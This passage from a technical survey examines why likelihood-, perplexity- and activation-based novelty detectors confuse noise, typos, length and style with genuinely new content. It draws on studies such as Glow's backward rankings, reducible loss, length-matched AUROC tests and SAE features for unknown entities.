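Using probability to detect novelty seems to avoid the need to choose directions. A generative model learns how probable each possible input is, and the detector flags the improbable ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this on a model called Glow. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it photographs of house numbers.

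Surprise is measured here in bits per dimension, where a dimension is one of the 3,072 color values in a picture and a lower figure means a likelier picture. Glow, trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, averaged 3.464 bits on new photographs of the same kind and 2.389 on the unfamiliar house numbers. Over a whole picture, the house numbers averaged about 3,300 fewer bits. Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem, and stopping Glow's training early didn't help. The effect ran in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers did not score the animals and vehicles as likelier.

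Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, trace the effect to the simplicity of the pictures. A model trained on the same photographs gave its highest likelihoods to pictures of a single flat color and its lowest to random pixels. To isolate the cause, they averaged the pixels of random pictures over larger and larger blocks until each picture was one color. The likelihood rose with each step. Across all their datasets, a picture's likelihood had a strong negative correlation with its compressed file size (beyond −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10).

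Their remedy subtracts the compressed size $L(x)$ from the surprise, with both in bits per dimension:

$$S(x)=-\log_2 p(x)-L(x).$$

A simple picture now needs a very low surprise to count as familiar. These are the AUROCs for Glow before and after the correction.

| Unfamiliar pictures | Surprise alone | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| Photographs from another collection, with 100 categories | 0.582 | 0.736 |
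| Random pixels | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The correction repairs the backward ranking of house numbers. It helps much less with photographs that differ in subject but not in style, which are the nearest equivalent to a new argument in ordinary prose. With a second model, PixelCNN++, it raised the AUROC for these photographs only from 0.526 to 0.535. Random pixels still get a perfect score, so the corrected detector still flags noise as novel. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports the same influence of complexity in diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator. Language models can also produce backward rankings, as the next section describes.

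A different remedy treats inputs that are too likely as suspicious. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose checking whether an input's likelihood is close to the usual value for familiar data. This catches several of the cases that plain likelihood misses. Li and colleagues object that "usual" depends on which property the builder measures. In a bell-shaped cloud of points centered on 0 with thousands of dimensions, nearly all points lie at about the same distance from the center, so a point exactly at the center is very unusual by its distance. But if the builder averages each point's coordinates instead, the center looks ordinary, because the average is always close to 0.

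### Why a perfect model of the familiar is not enough

A better model might seem to be the solution. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that the problem remains even when the model is exactly right. For continuous quantities such as activations, a model gives a density, which is probability per unit of space. If someone stretches part of the space, the density there falls, even though nothing about the inputs has changed. For a one-dimensional input $x$ and an invertible change of coordinates $f$,

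$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x))=\frac{p(x)}{|f'(x)|}.$$

Suppose a newspaper records a number $x$ between 0 and 1 for each letter it receives, and the density of $x$ is $2x$. A letter at 0.9 has a density of 1.8 and a letter at 0.1 has a density of 0.2, so the second looks more unusual. If the newspaper records $x^2$ instead, the density is 1 everywhere and all letters look equally unusual. If it records $x^4$, the first letter has a density of 0.62 and the second has a density of 50, so the ranking is reversed. The density is exactly correct in each case, and $x$, $x^2$ and $x^4$ all contain the same information about the letters.

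Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, a change of coordinates can give every input any density one likes. In two or more dimensions, it can even swap the densities of a normal input and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Mahalanobis distance avoids part of this problem, because every distance stays the same if the builder rotates or stretches the axes evenly and then recalculates the mean and covariance. Bending the axes changes the distances, and the layers of a language model bend them, so two layers can rank the same texts differently even when both fits are correct.

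Perplexity uses token probabilities, not densities, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly. Le Lan and Dinh point out that a similar freedom remains in choosing how to divide text into tokens, which language to use, and which inputs to count as the same. Suppose letter writers make a familiar argument 100 times as often as they repeat a rare slogan, but word the argument in 1,000 equally common ways and the slogan in only one. Each wording of the argument is then a tenth as probable as the slogan, so a detector that scores exact wording by its probability would rank the common argument as more novel.

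They recommend scoring an input by a ratio of two densities, $p(x)/p_{\text{background}}(x)$. A change of coordinates affects both densities equally, so the change cancels out. The complexity correction is a ratio of this kind, with a file compressor as the background model. The builder must choose the background, which amounts to guessing what anomalies look like. A concurrent paper they cite concludes that, without such a guess, no test can beat chance at separating familiar data from an unspecified alternative. A detector can still work in practice, but only if a good guess is built into its features, reference set or background.

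### Why noise is always surprising

Even if the guess is good and the detector reliably finds text unlike the archive, it will still flag random strings, which are more surprising per character than a new argument in plain English. If someone picks each character at random from 26 letters and 10 digits, even an ideal predictor faces $\log_2 36$, or about 5.2, bits of surprise per character. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) assumes that the lowest loss its models could reach on educational web pages is about 0.6 bits per byte, and a byte is roughly one character in plain English.

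Part of the surprise at any text comes from what nobody could have predicted, and part comes from what the model has yet to learn:

$$\text{expected surprise}=\text{entropy}+\text{excess entropy}.$$

A language model's average surprise at text is the sum of entropy, which is the unpredictability of the text itself, and an excess caused by the model's imperfect predictions. A new idea should show up in the excess, but *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) notes that the surprise at a single word does not reveal how much comes from each part. It says that finding out would require asking humans.

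Researchers who build curious agents, programs that explore without being told what to look for, ran into this problem decades ago. An agent that earns a reward whenever its predictions fail will seek out whatever it cannot predict, so it may never leave a television showing random static. This is known as the noisy-TV problem. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested it by adding a television to a simulated maze, along with an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still found the goal after long enough training. The paper adds that this can happen even when the world isn't random, because a weak learner, or one that sees only part of the situation, will find many things permanently unpredictable.

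An agent rewarded for novelty instead of failed predictions can still be drawn to static, because every frame of static is new. Random network distillation, a popular method, gives the agent a bonus for images unlike those it has already seen. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) found that static on a television in a maze earned the highest bonus. Ignoring anything the agent cannot influence also fails if the agent has a remote control, because it can then influence the television, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021).

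### Rewarding what can be learned

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who built some of the first curious agents, rewarded prediction error in 1990 and switched to rewarding improvement in 1991. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, argues that a dark room and a screen of white noise are equally boring. The dark room is already predictable and the noise never will be. Data is interesting while the observer is still finding regularities in it, so interestingness is the speed of learning:

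$$I(D,t)\sim\frac{\partial B(D,t)}{\partial t},$$

where $B$ measures how well the observer can compress the data $D$ at time $t$. In practice, the reward is the number of bits that the observer saves by improving its predictions. The law of gravity was interesting in this sense because it compressed a great many observations of falling objects into a short rule.

Learning progress depends on the learner. Schmidhuber's example is the digits of pi, which a short program can generate but which look random to a simple statistical learner. Encrypted text likewise looks random to anyone without the key. If a model makes no progress on a text, the text may therefore still have structure that the model cannot learn yet.

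Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, turned a related idea into a rule for choosing training data. They wanted to find the examples that would most improve a model's predictions on other data, without having to train on every candidate to find out. They use Bayes' rule to show that, for an ideal learner, what an example teaches about the other data equals what the other data teaches about the example. This allows them to approximate the benefit of an example as a difference between two losses:

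$$\text{reducible loss}=L[y\mid x;D_t]-L[y\mid x;D_{\text{ho}}].$$

Here $L$ is the loss on the label $y$ for input $x$. The first term comes from the current model, which has been trained on the data $D_t$. The second comes from a separate model trained on held-out data $D_{\text{ho}}$ from the same source. A familiar example scores low because its loss in the first term is low. A mislabeled example also scores low, because its loss is high in both terms and they cancel. An example scores high only if the current model gets it wrong and the separate model gets it right.

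One experiment used a version of CIFAR-10 in which 10% of the pictures had random labels. Training on the pictures with the highest loss, which were disproportionately the mislabeled ones, produced a final accuracy of 28%, compared with 85% for random selection and 91% for selection by reducible loss. When data is noisy, surprise alone can therefore be a very poor guide to which examples are worth training on.

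Used as a novelty detector, however, this formula would reject the letters the newspaper wants. Mindermann and colleagues note that it also gives low scores to outliers, because the held-out data contains few examples like them. They count this as an advantage, since rare examples matter less for average accuracy. But if a letter makes a new argument and no other letter makes a similar one, the model trained on held-out letters will have just as high a loss on it as the current model. Subtracting one loss from the other then gives the new argument a low score, as it does for noise.

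### A worked example with two kinds of letter

The newspaper could avoid this by letting the model read the new letter and testing what it has learned from it. It would need a follow-up sentence $c$ that restates the letter $a$ in other words or draws a consequence from it. The gain is the fall in surprise at the follow-up:

$$G=L(c)-L(c\mid a).$$

The figures below are invented to show how the test would work. They are in bits per token, and the follow-ups are as follows:

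- For the argument about empty seats: "A full minibus would pay less than a driver alone in a small car."
- For both versions of the argument about parking fees: "If it cost more to leave a car in the center, fewer people would drive there."
- For the random string, which has no restatement and no consequences: another random string.

| Letter | Surprise at the letter | Surprise at the follow-up, before reading | After reading | Gain |
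|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge each car for its empty seats, and neighbors will share rides. | 6.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Higher parking fees would cut traffic downtown. | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Hgiher parkin fes wuold cut trafic dwontown. | 9.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| xq7 vvlo pf3 mmzt 0rk | 14.0 | 14.0 | 13.8 | 0.2 |

The random string has the highest surprise, followed by the typos and then the new argument, but the new argument has by far the largest gain. The random string has a small gain because the model learns its format, such as the short clusters of letters and digits, and then has nothing more to learn.

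The follow-up must not repeat the letter, because language models are good at copying. Many contain circuits called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever came after it. If the newspaper showed the model the same letter twice, the surprise would fall almost to zero for both the new argument and the random string. The gain would then be about 6 bits for the new argument and 14 for the random string, so noise would again rank highest.

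Even with a good follow-up, a gain can have other explanations. The sentence about the minibus shares a subject and the word "car" with the letter, so any text about cars might make it easier to predict. The newspaper could control for this by measuring the gain from a copy of the letter with its words shuffled, then subtracting that from the original gain. Arbitrary facts are harder to exclude. If a letter says that the parking office has moved to 14 Elm Street, the model will predict a restatement of the new address much better, although the letter contains no new idea. Consequences are a better test than restatements because an argument has consequences in many more situations than an address does. But a false argument can have as many consequences as a true one, so a high gain would not show that the argument was good.

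### Learnability in language models

In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with about 1 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and tracked its loss on roughly 320,000 other tokens. The loss stayed low for 51% of these tokens, fell noticeably for 26%, rose for 12% and stayed high for 11%. They think the tokens whose loss stayed high are probably unpredictable by nature, and many of those they examined were noisy.

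They then applied the same kind of subtraction as Mindermann and colleagues to each token. The second loss came from a reference model trained on carefully chosen mathematical text, and the main model learned only from the 60% of tokens with the largest difference. Its average score on a set of mathematics tests was 38.1%, compared with 21.6% for a model trained on every token. The method finds useful material, but usefulness is defined by the reference model. Tokens that resemble the chosen text score highly, while those in an unprecedented argument might not.

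A loss that stays high is also weak evidence of noise. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tracked the losses of individual tokens over a training run and found that each tends to drop in a short, distinct step, with timing that varies widely between tokens. The examples it shows have an especially clear signal, but they suggest that a test that stopped early would misclassify some learnable content as noise.

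Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. A rough version is the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. Loss on random data stays high and hardly changes, so the area is almost zero. The area is also small for repetitive data, because there is little to learn. They find that the measure tracks how well models do on later tasks. However, it describes whole datasets, and a single letter is far too short to produce such a training curve.

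These studies measure learnability for single tokens and for large collections. None measures it for a single argument, using restatements and consequences that the model has not seen, and then checks the result against expert judgement. In chess, researchers have filtered ideas by whether they can be taught, as a later section describes. It is also unclear who would write the restatements and consequences. People could write them for a few letters, but not for everything a group of AI agents writes. If a language model wrote them, the test would depend on whether that model could work out what follows from the new argument.

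## Experiments that change wording and meaning separately

In a simpler experiment, which needs no restatements or consequences, the researcher changes only the form of a text, or only its content, and checks which change raises the novelty score. Changing only one is difficult. Spam tends to be longer than ordinary messages, restaurant reviews use different nouns from film reviews, and a misspelled question is harder to answer. A detector that seems to respond to content may be responding to one of these differences instead.

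### An early comparison on reviews and news

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* compared two detectors that use only a model's outputs. The first used the perplexity of GPT-2, an early language model, after fine-tuning on the reference set. The second used the confidence of RoBERTa, another early model, after training it to sort the reference texts into categories. RoBERTa gives each category a probability, and the detector flags a text if even the highest probability is low.

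They began with artificial data, for which they could calculate the ideal version of each detector. Each input was a list of 200 numbers, divided into semantic features, whose averages differed between the two categories, and background features, whose averages were the same in both. When the semantic features changed, confidence was generally the better detector. When only the background features changed, confidence could not detect the change, because the ideal classifier gives those features a weight of zero. The probability of the whole input could, because it depends on every feature.

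The researchers then tested the detectors on 14 pairs of real text collections, two with a semantic shift and twelve with a background shift. The table gives the AUROC for five of the pairs. Its last column shows results for a classifier that used only which words each text contained. Unlike the detectors, it was trained on labeled examples of both groups.

| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Shift | Perplexity | Confidence | Words alone, with labels |
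|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News on 5 topics | News on 36 other topics | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 | 0.720 |
| Wikipedia, 4 categories | Wikipedia, 10 other categories | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 | 0.996 |
| Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Background | 0.979 | 0.662 | 1.000 |
| Short film reviews | Business reviews | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 | 0.998 |
| Long film reviews | Business reviews | Background | 0.779 | 0.671 | 1.000 |

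Confidence detected both semantic shifts better than perplexity did, while perplexity did better on eleven of the twelve background shifts. Two further experiments, which changed the texts gradually, showed the same pattern. Perplexity became a better detector as the researchers added more unrelated text to film reviews, and confidence became a better detector as they moved more news topics out of the reference set.

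Neither detector suits the newspaper. Perplexity separated short film reviews from long ones almost perfectly, although both contain opinions about films. On all twelve background shifts, the classifier that used only words scored at least 0.967, so vocabulary alone is enough to distinguish these texts.

Confidence has a different weakness, because it depends on how hard the task is for the classifier. The RoBERTa trained on short film reviews was slightly more accurate at telling praise from complaint in business reviews than in film reviews, and its confidence barely distinguished the two kinds of review (AUROC 0.575). Another RoBERTa lost 22.6 percentage points of accuracy on an unfamiliar set of sentence pairs, and its confidence distinguished them from familiar pairs with an AUROC of 0.787. If the newspaper trained a classifier to sort letters by topic, the classifier would easily file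 a new argument about parking under parking, and the detector would miss it.

### Edits that make a text look more familiar

The same paper also tested small edits to sentence pairs from a standard dataset, where the original task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.439 when one word was misspelled, so the misspelled pairs looked slightly more familiar than the originals. Adding the phrase "and true is true" five times gave an AUROC of 0.196. The lowest value, 0.045, came from pairs in which the second sentence repeated most of the first but replaced a word with its opposite.

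The researchers attribute this to repetition. Language models copy well, so a text that repeats itself has low perplexity no matter how strange it is. If an AI agent quoted a long, familiar document and added one new sentence, its output could get a low score for the same reason.

In the most carefully controlled set, people changed as few words as possible in each film review to turn praise into complaint, or the reverse, leaving length, subject and style almost unchanged. Perplexity scored 0.535 and confidence 0.637. The paper counts these scores as a failure to detect a semantic shift, but the reference set already contained both favorable and unfavorable reviews, so a detector of new ideas would be right to ignore a reversed review.

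### Typos and the model's own performance

Suresh and colleagues looked at activations rather than output measures such as perplexity and confidence, using the small model they had trained on stories without typos. They swapped neighboring letters, replaced letters with nearby keys or changed capitalization, making one change per affected word. The model reads one character at a time and the typos keep each word's length, so the number of tokens stays the same. The number of active SAE features rose almost linearly with the share of words containing typos. With a typo in every word, layer 6 had nearly 30% more active features than with clean text.

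Style also raised the score. The table shows the average SAE energy at the same layer. SAE energy combines reconstruction error with the activity of rare features.

| Text | Average energy |
|---|---|
| Simple stories without typos | 527.9 |
| More modern poetry | 558.0 |
| Simple stories with typos in half the words | 568.7 |
| Shakespeare | 600.4 |

The misspelled stories contain no new ideas, yet they score higher than the poems. Shakespeare scores highest, but its vocabulary, grammar and subjects are all new to a model trained only on simple stories, and the score does not measure how much each contributes.

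Energy was also better than Mahalanobis distance at detecting misspelled stories. Its AUROC was 0.815, compared with 0.762 for Mahalanobis distance, when 20% of the words had typos, and 0.999 compared with 0.982 when 80% did. But a higher AUROC on this test is worse for finding new ideas, because every misspelled story the detector flags is a false alarm.

Suresh and colleagues then added typos to MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. With typos in 5% of the words, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. The accuracy of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, fell from 82.1% to 74.9%, and to 68.8% with typos in 75% of the words. The accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model from 2025, fell from 91.3% to 86.5% at the 5% level, even though most of its written reasoning suggested that it had detected the typos. In Llama,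 the number of active features at layer 19 rose as more words contained typos.

Llama may have memorized some of the original questions, so the researchers repeated the test on a version built to avoid this. Typos in 75% of the words lowered Llama's accuracy from 53.7% to 46.3%, and the number of active features rose by up to 10.2%. The loss of 7.4 points is less than half the loss from typos in 5% of the words on the original test. Part of the original loss may therefore have come from disturbing memorized wording. Llama's tokenizer usually splits a misspelled word into more tokens than a correct one, which gives features more chances to become active and may explain some of the extra features.

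For an editor looking for new arguments, these alarms are false, because typos don't change a question's meaning. They still seem useful to an operator who wants to know when a model is performing poorly, because the typos that raise the score also lower the model's accuracy. But the feature counts and accuracies are averages over a whole test, so they don't show that the questions with the most extra features are the ones Llama gets wrong.

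A more direct check is to remove the disturbance from the activations and see whether accuracy recovers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on passages that speech-recognition software had transcribed with errors, so that its SAE features on these passages moved toward their average on clean ones. The share of questions it answered exactly right rose from 49.5% to 58.3% on the passages with errors, but it rose almost as much on clean passages, from 60.0% to 67.9%. Repairing damage from transcription errors cannot explain the gain on clean passages, so it remains unclear whether the extra features cause the mistakes.

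There is better evidence that the score identifies something the model can learn. The researchers sorted stories with typos in 80% of the words into ten equal groups by energy and fine-tuned the small model on each group separately. Its final loss on other misspelled stories was 2.9% lower after training on the highest-energy group than after training on the lowest. The difference was 1.6% when they sorted by Mahalanobis distance and only 0.1% when they sorted by the entropy of the model's predictions. So the model did learn more from the high-energy stories, but it was learning to read typos. A test of learnability would need the same controls on wording as a test of distance.

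### When length does the work

A difference in average length is easier to overlook in a list of flagged texts than spelling is. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* tested several scores on activations from Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. One, based on how widely activations spread across a text's tokens, separated spam from ordinary text messages with an AUROC of 0.919. But the spam messages were about 2.3 times as long on average.

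To remove this advantage, the paper sorts the messages into bins by their number of tokens and draws equal numbers of spam and ordinary messages from each bin. A bin with 30 ordinary messages and 5 spam messages, for example, contributes 5 of each. After this matching, the AUROC fell to 0.530, close to chance. For jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to break its safety rules, it fell from 0.836 to 0.455.

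Length does not explain every success. On spam, a Mahalanobis distance built from nine measurements of how activations change between layers went from 0.828 to 0.848 after matching for length. Another score rose from 0.528 to 0.805, so the difference in length had been hiding a real difference between the groups.

Matching also removes messages from the test. For the nine-measurement distance, only 30% of the spam data remained. Very long spam drops out because no ordinary message is as long, and it may have been easy to recognize for reasons other than its length. The fall to 0.530 therefore shows that the score was of little use among messages of similar length, but it does not prove that length alone produced the 0.919.

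### A useful feature and a backward score

Length matching did not fix a second problem, which is that distance from the reference average can rank texts backward. In a test on tweets, the reference set contained only tweets without hate speech, and the detector was supposed to give hateful tweets a higher score. The nine-measurement distance got an AUROC of 0.444, which means it tended to score hateful tweets as more familiar than harmless ones. A linear classifier trained with labels on the same nine measurements reached 0.644 on the same tweets, so the measurements did contain some information about hate speech.

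One might guess that the hateful tweets lay closer to the center of the reference set. In fact their own center was farther away than that of the harmless test tweets. The explanation comes from what a mean squared distance measures. Take a single measurement, and let $\mu$ be the reference mean, $x_1,\dots,x_n$ the texts in some group, and $m$ that group's own mean. Adding and subtracting $m$ gives

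$$x_i-\mu=(x_i-m)+(m-\mu).$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over the group produces three terms:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(x_i-\mu)^2=(m-\mu)^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(x_i-m)^2+\frac{2(m-\mu)}{n}\sum_i(x_i-m).$$

The last term is zero, because a group's deviations from its own mean always add up to zero. This leaves

$$\text{mean squared distance}=\text{squared displacement of the center}+\text{spread}.$$

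Mahalanobis distance adds up such squares along separate, rescaled directions, so the identity holds for it too.

Suppose a newspaper places ten letters on an axis, with its archive's mean at 0. The five letters with familiar arguments lie at −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The five with new arguments lie at 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 1.5.

| Group | Center | Squared displacement | Spread | Mean squared distance |
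|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar arguments | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| New arguments | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The new letters' center is farther from 0, but the letters are so tightly packed that their mean squared distance is much smaller. Each new letter is farther from 0 than only one of the five familiar letters, the one at 0, so 5 of the 25 pairs are in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 0.20. A classifier that ranked letters from left to right along the same axis would put each new letter above three familiar ones (those at −4, −2 and 0) and get an AUROC of 0.60.

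The real data shows the same pattern. The table gives the difference between the unfamiliar and familiar groups in each part of the identity, for held-out texts matched by length.

| Unfamiliar group | Displacement | Spread | Mean squared distance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chatbot conversations | +0.7 | −2.4 | −1.7 | 0.457 |
| Hateful tweets | +0.4 | −2.1 | −1.7 | 0.444 |
| Jailbreaks | +4.1 | −1.1 | +3.0 | 0.657 |
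| Spam | +5.1 | +4.3 | +9.4 | 0.742 |

All four centers are farther from the reference than the centers of the familiar groups. The ranking reverses for toxic conversations and hateful tweets, which are tightly clustered and only slightly displaced. For toxic conversations, the sample was too small to rule out chance.

The paper tested whether spread was responsible by moving the unfamiliar points toward or away from their center until both groups had the same spread. The AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545 for hateful tweets and from 0.457 to 0.572 for toxic conversations. For spam, which had been more spread out than ordinary messages, it fell from 0.742 to 0.636. This adjustment helps diagnose the problem but can't be used to fix it, because it requires knowing in advance which texts are unfamiliar and may move points to positions that no real text would produce.

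Reversing the score is not a good fix either. It would raise 0.444 to 0.556, still well below the classifier's 0.644, and it would lower the 0.742 for spam to 0.258. The builder would again need labeled examples to know which scores to reverse.

Nobody has established why the hateful tweets are so tightly grouped. They may have similar wording, the grouping may reflect how the data was collected, or the model may process them more uniformly.

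### Irony, and tests where the ranking was not backward

Toxicity might have been a special case, so the paper tested a new task, for which the nine measurements, the model and the direction of the score were fixed before any results were seen. The detector had to score ironic tweets higher than tweets without irony. Irony can reverse a sentence's meaning without changing its words, so it is a hard test for any method that reacts to wording. On 310 tweets of each kind, matched for length, the distance again tended to score the ironic tweets lower, with an AUROC of 0.435 (95% confidence interval 0.396 to 0.474). A nearest-neighbor distance did slightly worse, at 0.415, while a classifier trained with labels reached 0.614. As before, the ironic tweets had a more distant center and a smaller spread.

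The reversal was weaker, at 0.467, on a separate collection of online comments. An earlier round on the same source had been inconclusive. The original pattern also held across five small models from four families. Of the 20 combinations of model and task, 19 fell on the same side of chance as before, and the other was exactly at chance.

The reversal did not occur in every comparison. In ten further comparisons from the paper's stored results, five AUROCs were reliably above 0.5, five were inconclusive and none was reliably below. The highest was 0.792, for encyclopedia entries, and news articles reached 0.687. Two more collections of offensive or toxic text scored slightly below 0.5, but not by enough to rule out chance. Backward rankings are therefore a risk in particular tasks, and a builder cannot tell from the reference set which tasks those are.

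The detector's success also depended on how it summarized the activations. In another comparison, the detector averaged the final layer's activations over all tokens and measured the distance to the ten nearest reference texts. These are the AUROCs for unfamiliar topics and requests, with similar word counts in both groups.

| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Nearest neighbors, final layer | Nine measurements |
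|---|---|---|---|
| World news | Sports news | 0.904 | 0.681 |
| Five kinds of request to a digital assistant | Two other kinds | 0.806 | 0.509 |
| News on five topics | News on all other topics | 0.638 | 0.510 |
| 50 kinds of banking question | 27 other kinds | 0.573 | 0.529 |

Nearest neighbors in the final layer give the best evidence so far that a label-free score can respond to a change of subject when length is not a clue. On a slightly different sample of the same news, they scored 0.924, compared with 0.539 for perplexity. But the result weakens as the unfamiliar texts become more similar to the familiar ones. The score is only slightly better than chance on the banking questions, which all concern the same business and differ only in what the customer wants. Those questions are the closest in the table to a new argument on an old topic. On toxic conversations, the nearest-neighbor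 score was further below chance than the nine measurements, at 0.302 against 0.457.

### Evidence on layers, mostly from image models

If early layers handled form and late layers handled meaning, a builder could avoid false alarms by reading only the late ones. The most detailed evidence comes from image models. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on four layers of an image classifier. Their detector compares an image's features with the average features of the category the classifier assigns it.

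Pictures with artificial corruption, such as noise or blur, were easier to detect in earlier layers, and in the final layer they largely overlapped with clean pictures. Objects from categories outside the training data were easiest to detect in the final layer. Two other collections did not fit this pattern of surface shifts showing up in earlier layers and semantic shifts in the final one. Close-ups of textures, which the researchers count as a semantic shift, were easier to detect in earlier layers. Paintings, cartoons and other renditions of familiar objects, which count as a surface shift, were easiest to detect in the final layer. Earlier layers seem to pick up changes in fine visual detail, while the final layer picks up changes in the overall look of an object, and a change of style can affect either.

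In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) compared seven families of vision model and found that the final layer was usually the best single choice, while early layers were generally weak. The method may partly explain why these results are less favorable to early layers than those of Karmacharya and colleagues, who gave each layer its own SAE. Meza De la Jara and colleagues fed each layer's activations into the component that the model normally uses to read its last layer, which puts early layers at a disadvantage.

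Both groups found that combining layers helps. With one model, Meza De la Jara and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar pictures. A combination of layers reduced the share of unfamiliar pictures accepted at that threshold from 42% to 31%. The best combination varied between reference sets, so one that works for one set may not work for another.

Even a single layer holds different kinds of evidence in different directions. In *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025) studied only the activations that feed an image classifier's final decision. They divided the directions in this layer into those that strongly affect the decision and those that barely do. For pictures very unlike the training categories, such as textures, similarity to the training pictures gave an average AUROC of 0.927 along the weak directions and 0.763 along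 the strong ones. For objects close to the training categories, the strong directions did better, at 0.702 against 0.675. The researchers explain that training pulls every picture toward a known category along the strong directions, but not along the weak ones, so very strange pictures look normal along the strong directions.

A language model has no such short list of categories, and little evidence from language suggests that late layers ignore form. In the small story model, different layers flagged largely the same stories. In Llama 3.1 8B, Suresh and colleagues found that typos in 80% of the words still raised the average energy of simple stories at layer 19 of 32, from 771.8 to 858.9. No experiment here compares the effects of typos and new topics across the layers of a large language model, and a builder would need that comparison to choose a layer.

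### What a claim to detect meaning has to rule out

If the newspaper's staff believe their detector finds new arguments, they can bin the letters by length, as in the spam test, to check whether it is responding to length instead. They should also calculate the AUROC that length alone would give. In the irony test, that AUROC was 0.500 after matching, so length could not have produced the result.

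To test the effect of style, the staff would have to rewrite letters, with the same people writing both familiar and new arguments in formal prose, in casual prose and with typos. The hardest test would compare new arguments in formal prose with familiar ones in the strangest form. A detector that responded only to unusual form would score below 0.5 on it. If the staff compared only formal letters, form could not mislead the detector, but we would learn little about how it handles real mail. They could also train a classifier on word counts alone. If it separated new arguments from familiar ones almost perfectly, as it did with the reviews, the detector might have needed only vocabulary to tell them apart.

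Experiments should vary language in the same way, by translating both familiar and new arguments. Adding examples to the reference set, as Feng and colleagues did with Swahili, helps only with languages the detector's builder expects.

Difficulty is the factor that these experiments control for least. A long chain of familiar reasoning may disturb a model's activations more than a simple new idea. Typos also make a text harder to process, as the fall in MMLU scores suggests. The staff could ask the model factual questions about each letter and compare only letters on which it scores equally well. If the detector's advantage then disappeared, the detector would have been measuring how hard the text was for the model.

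Finally, the staff have to decide before the test that a high score means "new", and keep to that decision even if the AUROC is below 0.5. The topic comparisons with nearest neighbors fixed the meaning of a high score in advance and matched word counts, but they did not control for vocabulary, style or difficulty. None of the experiments in this section tests the same new argument in several forms, so none shows that a score depends on the argument rather than its wording.

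## Experiments that separate unfamiliar content from nonsense

It is hard to rewrite a single argument in several forms, but researchers can collect hundreds of names and short descriptions of events. They can compare a real name that a model has never learned with an invented one, or a description of a strange but possible event with a meaningless one. These comparisons test the harder part of a useful detector's job, which is to pick out the meaningful inputs among unfamiliar ones.

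### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for SAE features that show whether a model can recall facts about a name. They asked Gemma 2, an open Google model, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They dropped the names in between. They then recorded the features at the last token of each name and scored every feature:

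$$s=f_{\text{unknown}}-f_{\text{known}},$$

where each $f$ is the share of names in that group on which the feature was active. A feature active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. They ranked the features by their lowest score across the four types of name, so a feature that worked only for films would not qualify. The best features were in the middle layers.

The top feature also influences what the model does. The researchers added its direction $d$ to the activations of Gemma's chat version:

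$$x_{\text{new}}=x+\alpha d.$$

With $\alpha$ set so that the added vector was about twice as long as the original activations, the 2-billion-parameter model refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It even refused to answer about a well-known basketball player. Adding such a large vector could disrupt a model in many ways, so the opposite test is more convincing. When the researchers changed the model's parameters so that no component could write along this direction, refusals fell sharply. Adding the feature for known names instead led the model to invent facts about "Wilson Brown", a nonexistent player.

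They also found part of the mechanism. Some attention heads, which move information between tokens, carry facts from a name to the end of the question. Adding the unknown-name feature made these heads draw less on the name.

The model has an internal signal for unfamiliar names and uses it, but the signal does not show why a name is unfamiliar. The same feature is active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and on "Turquoise Submarine", an altered Beatles title. Features of this kind were also more active on 283 real songs that were probably new to the models because they came out after the training data ended. Typos and new content can therefore both raise the signal.

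### Famous, obscure and invented names

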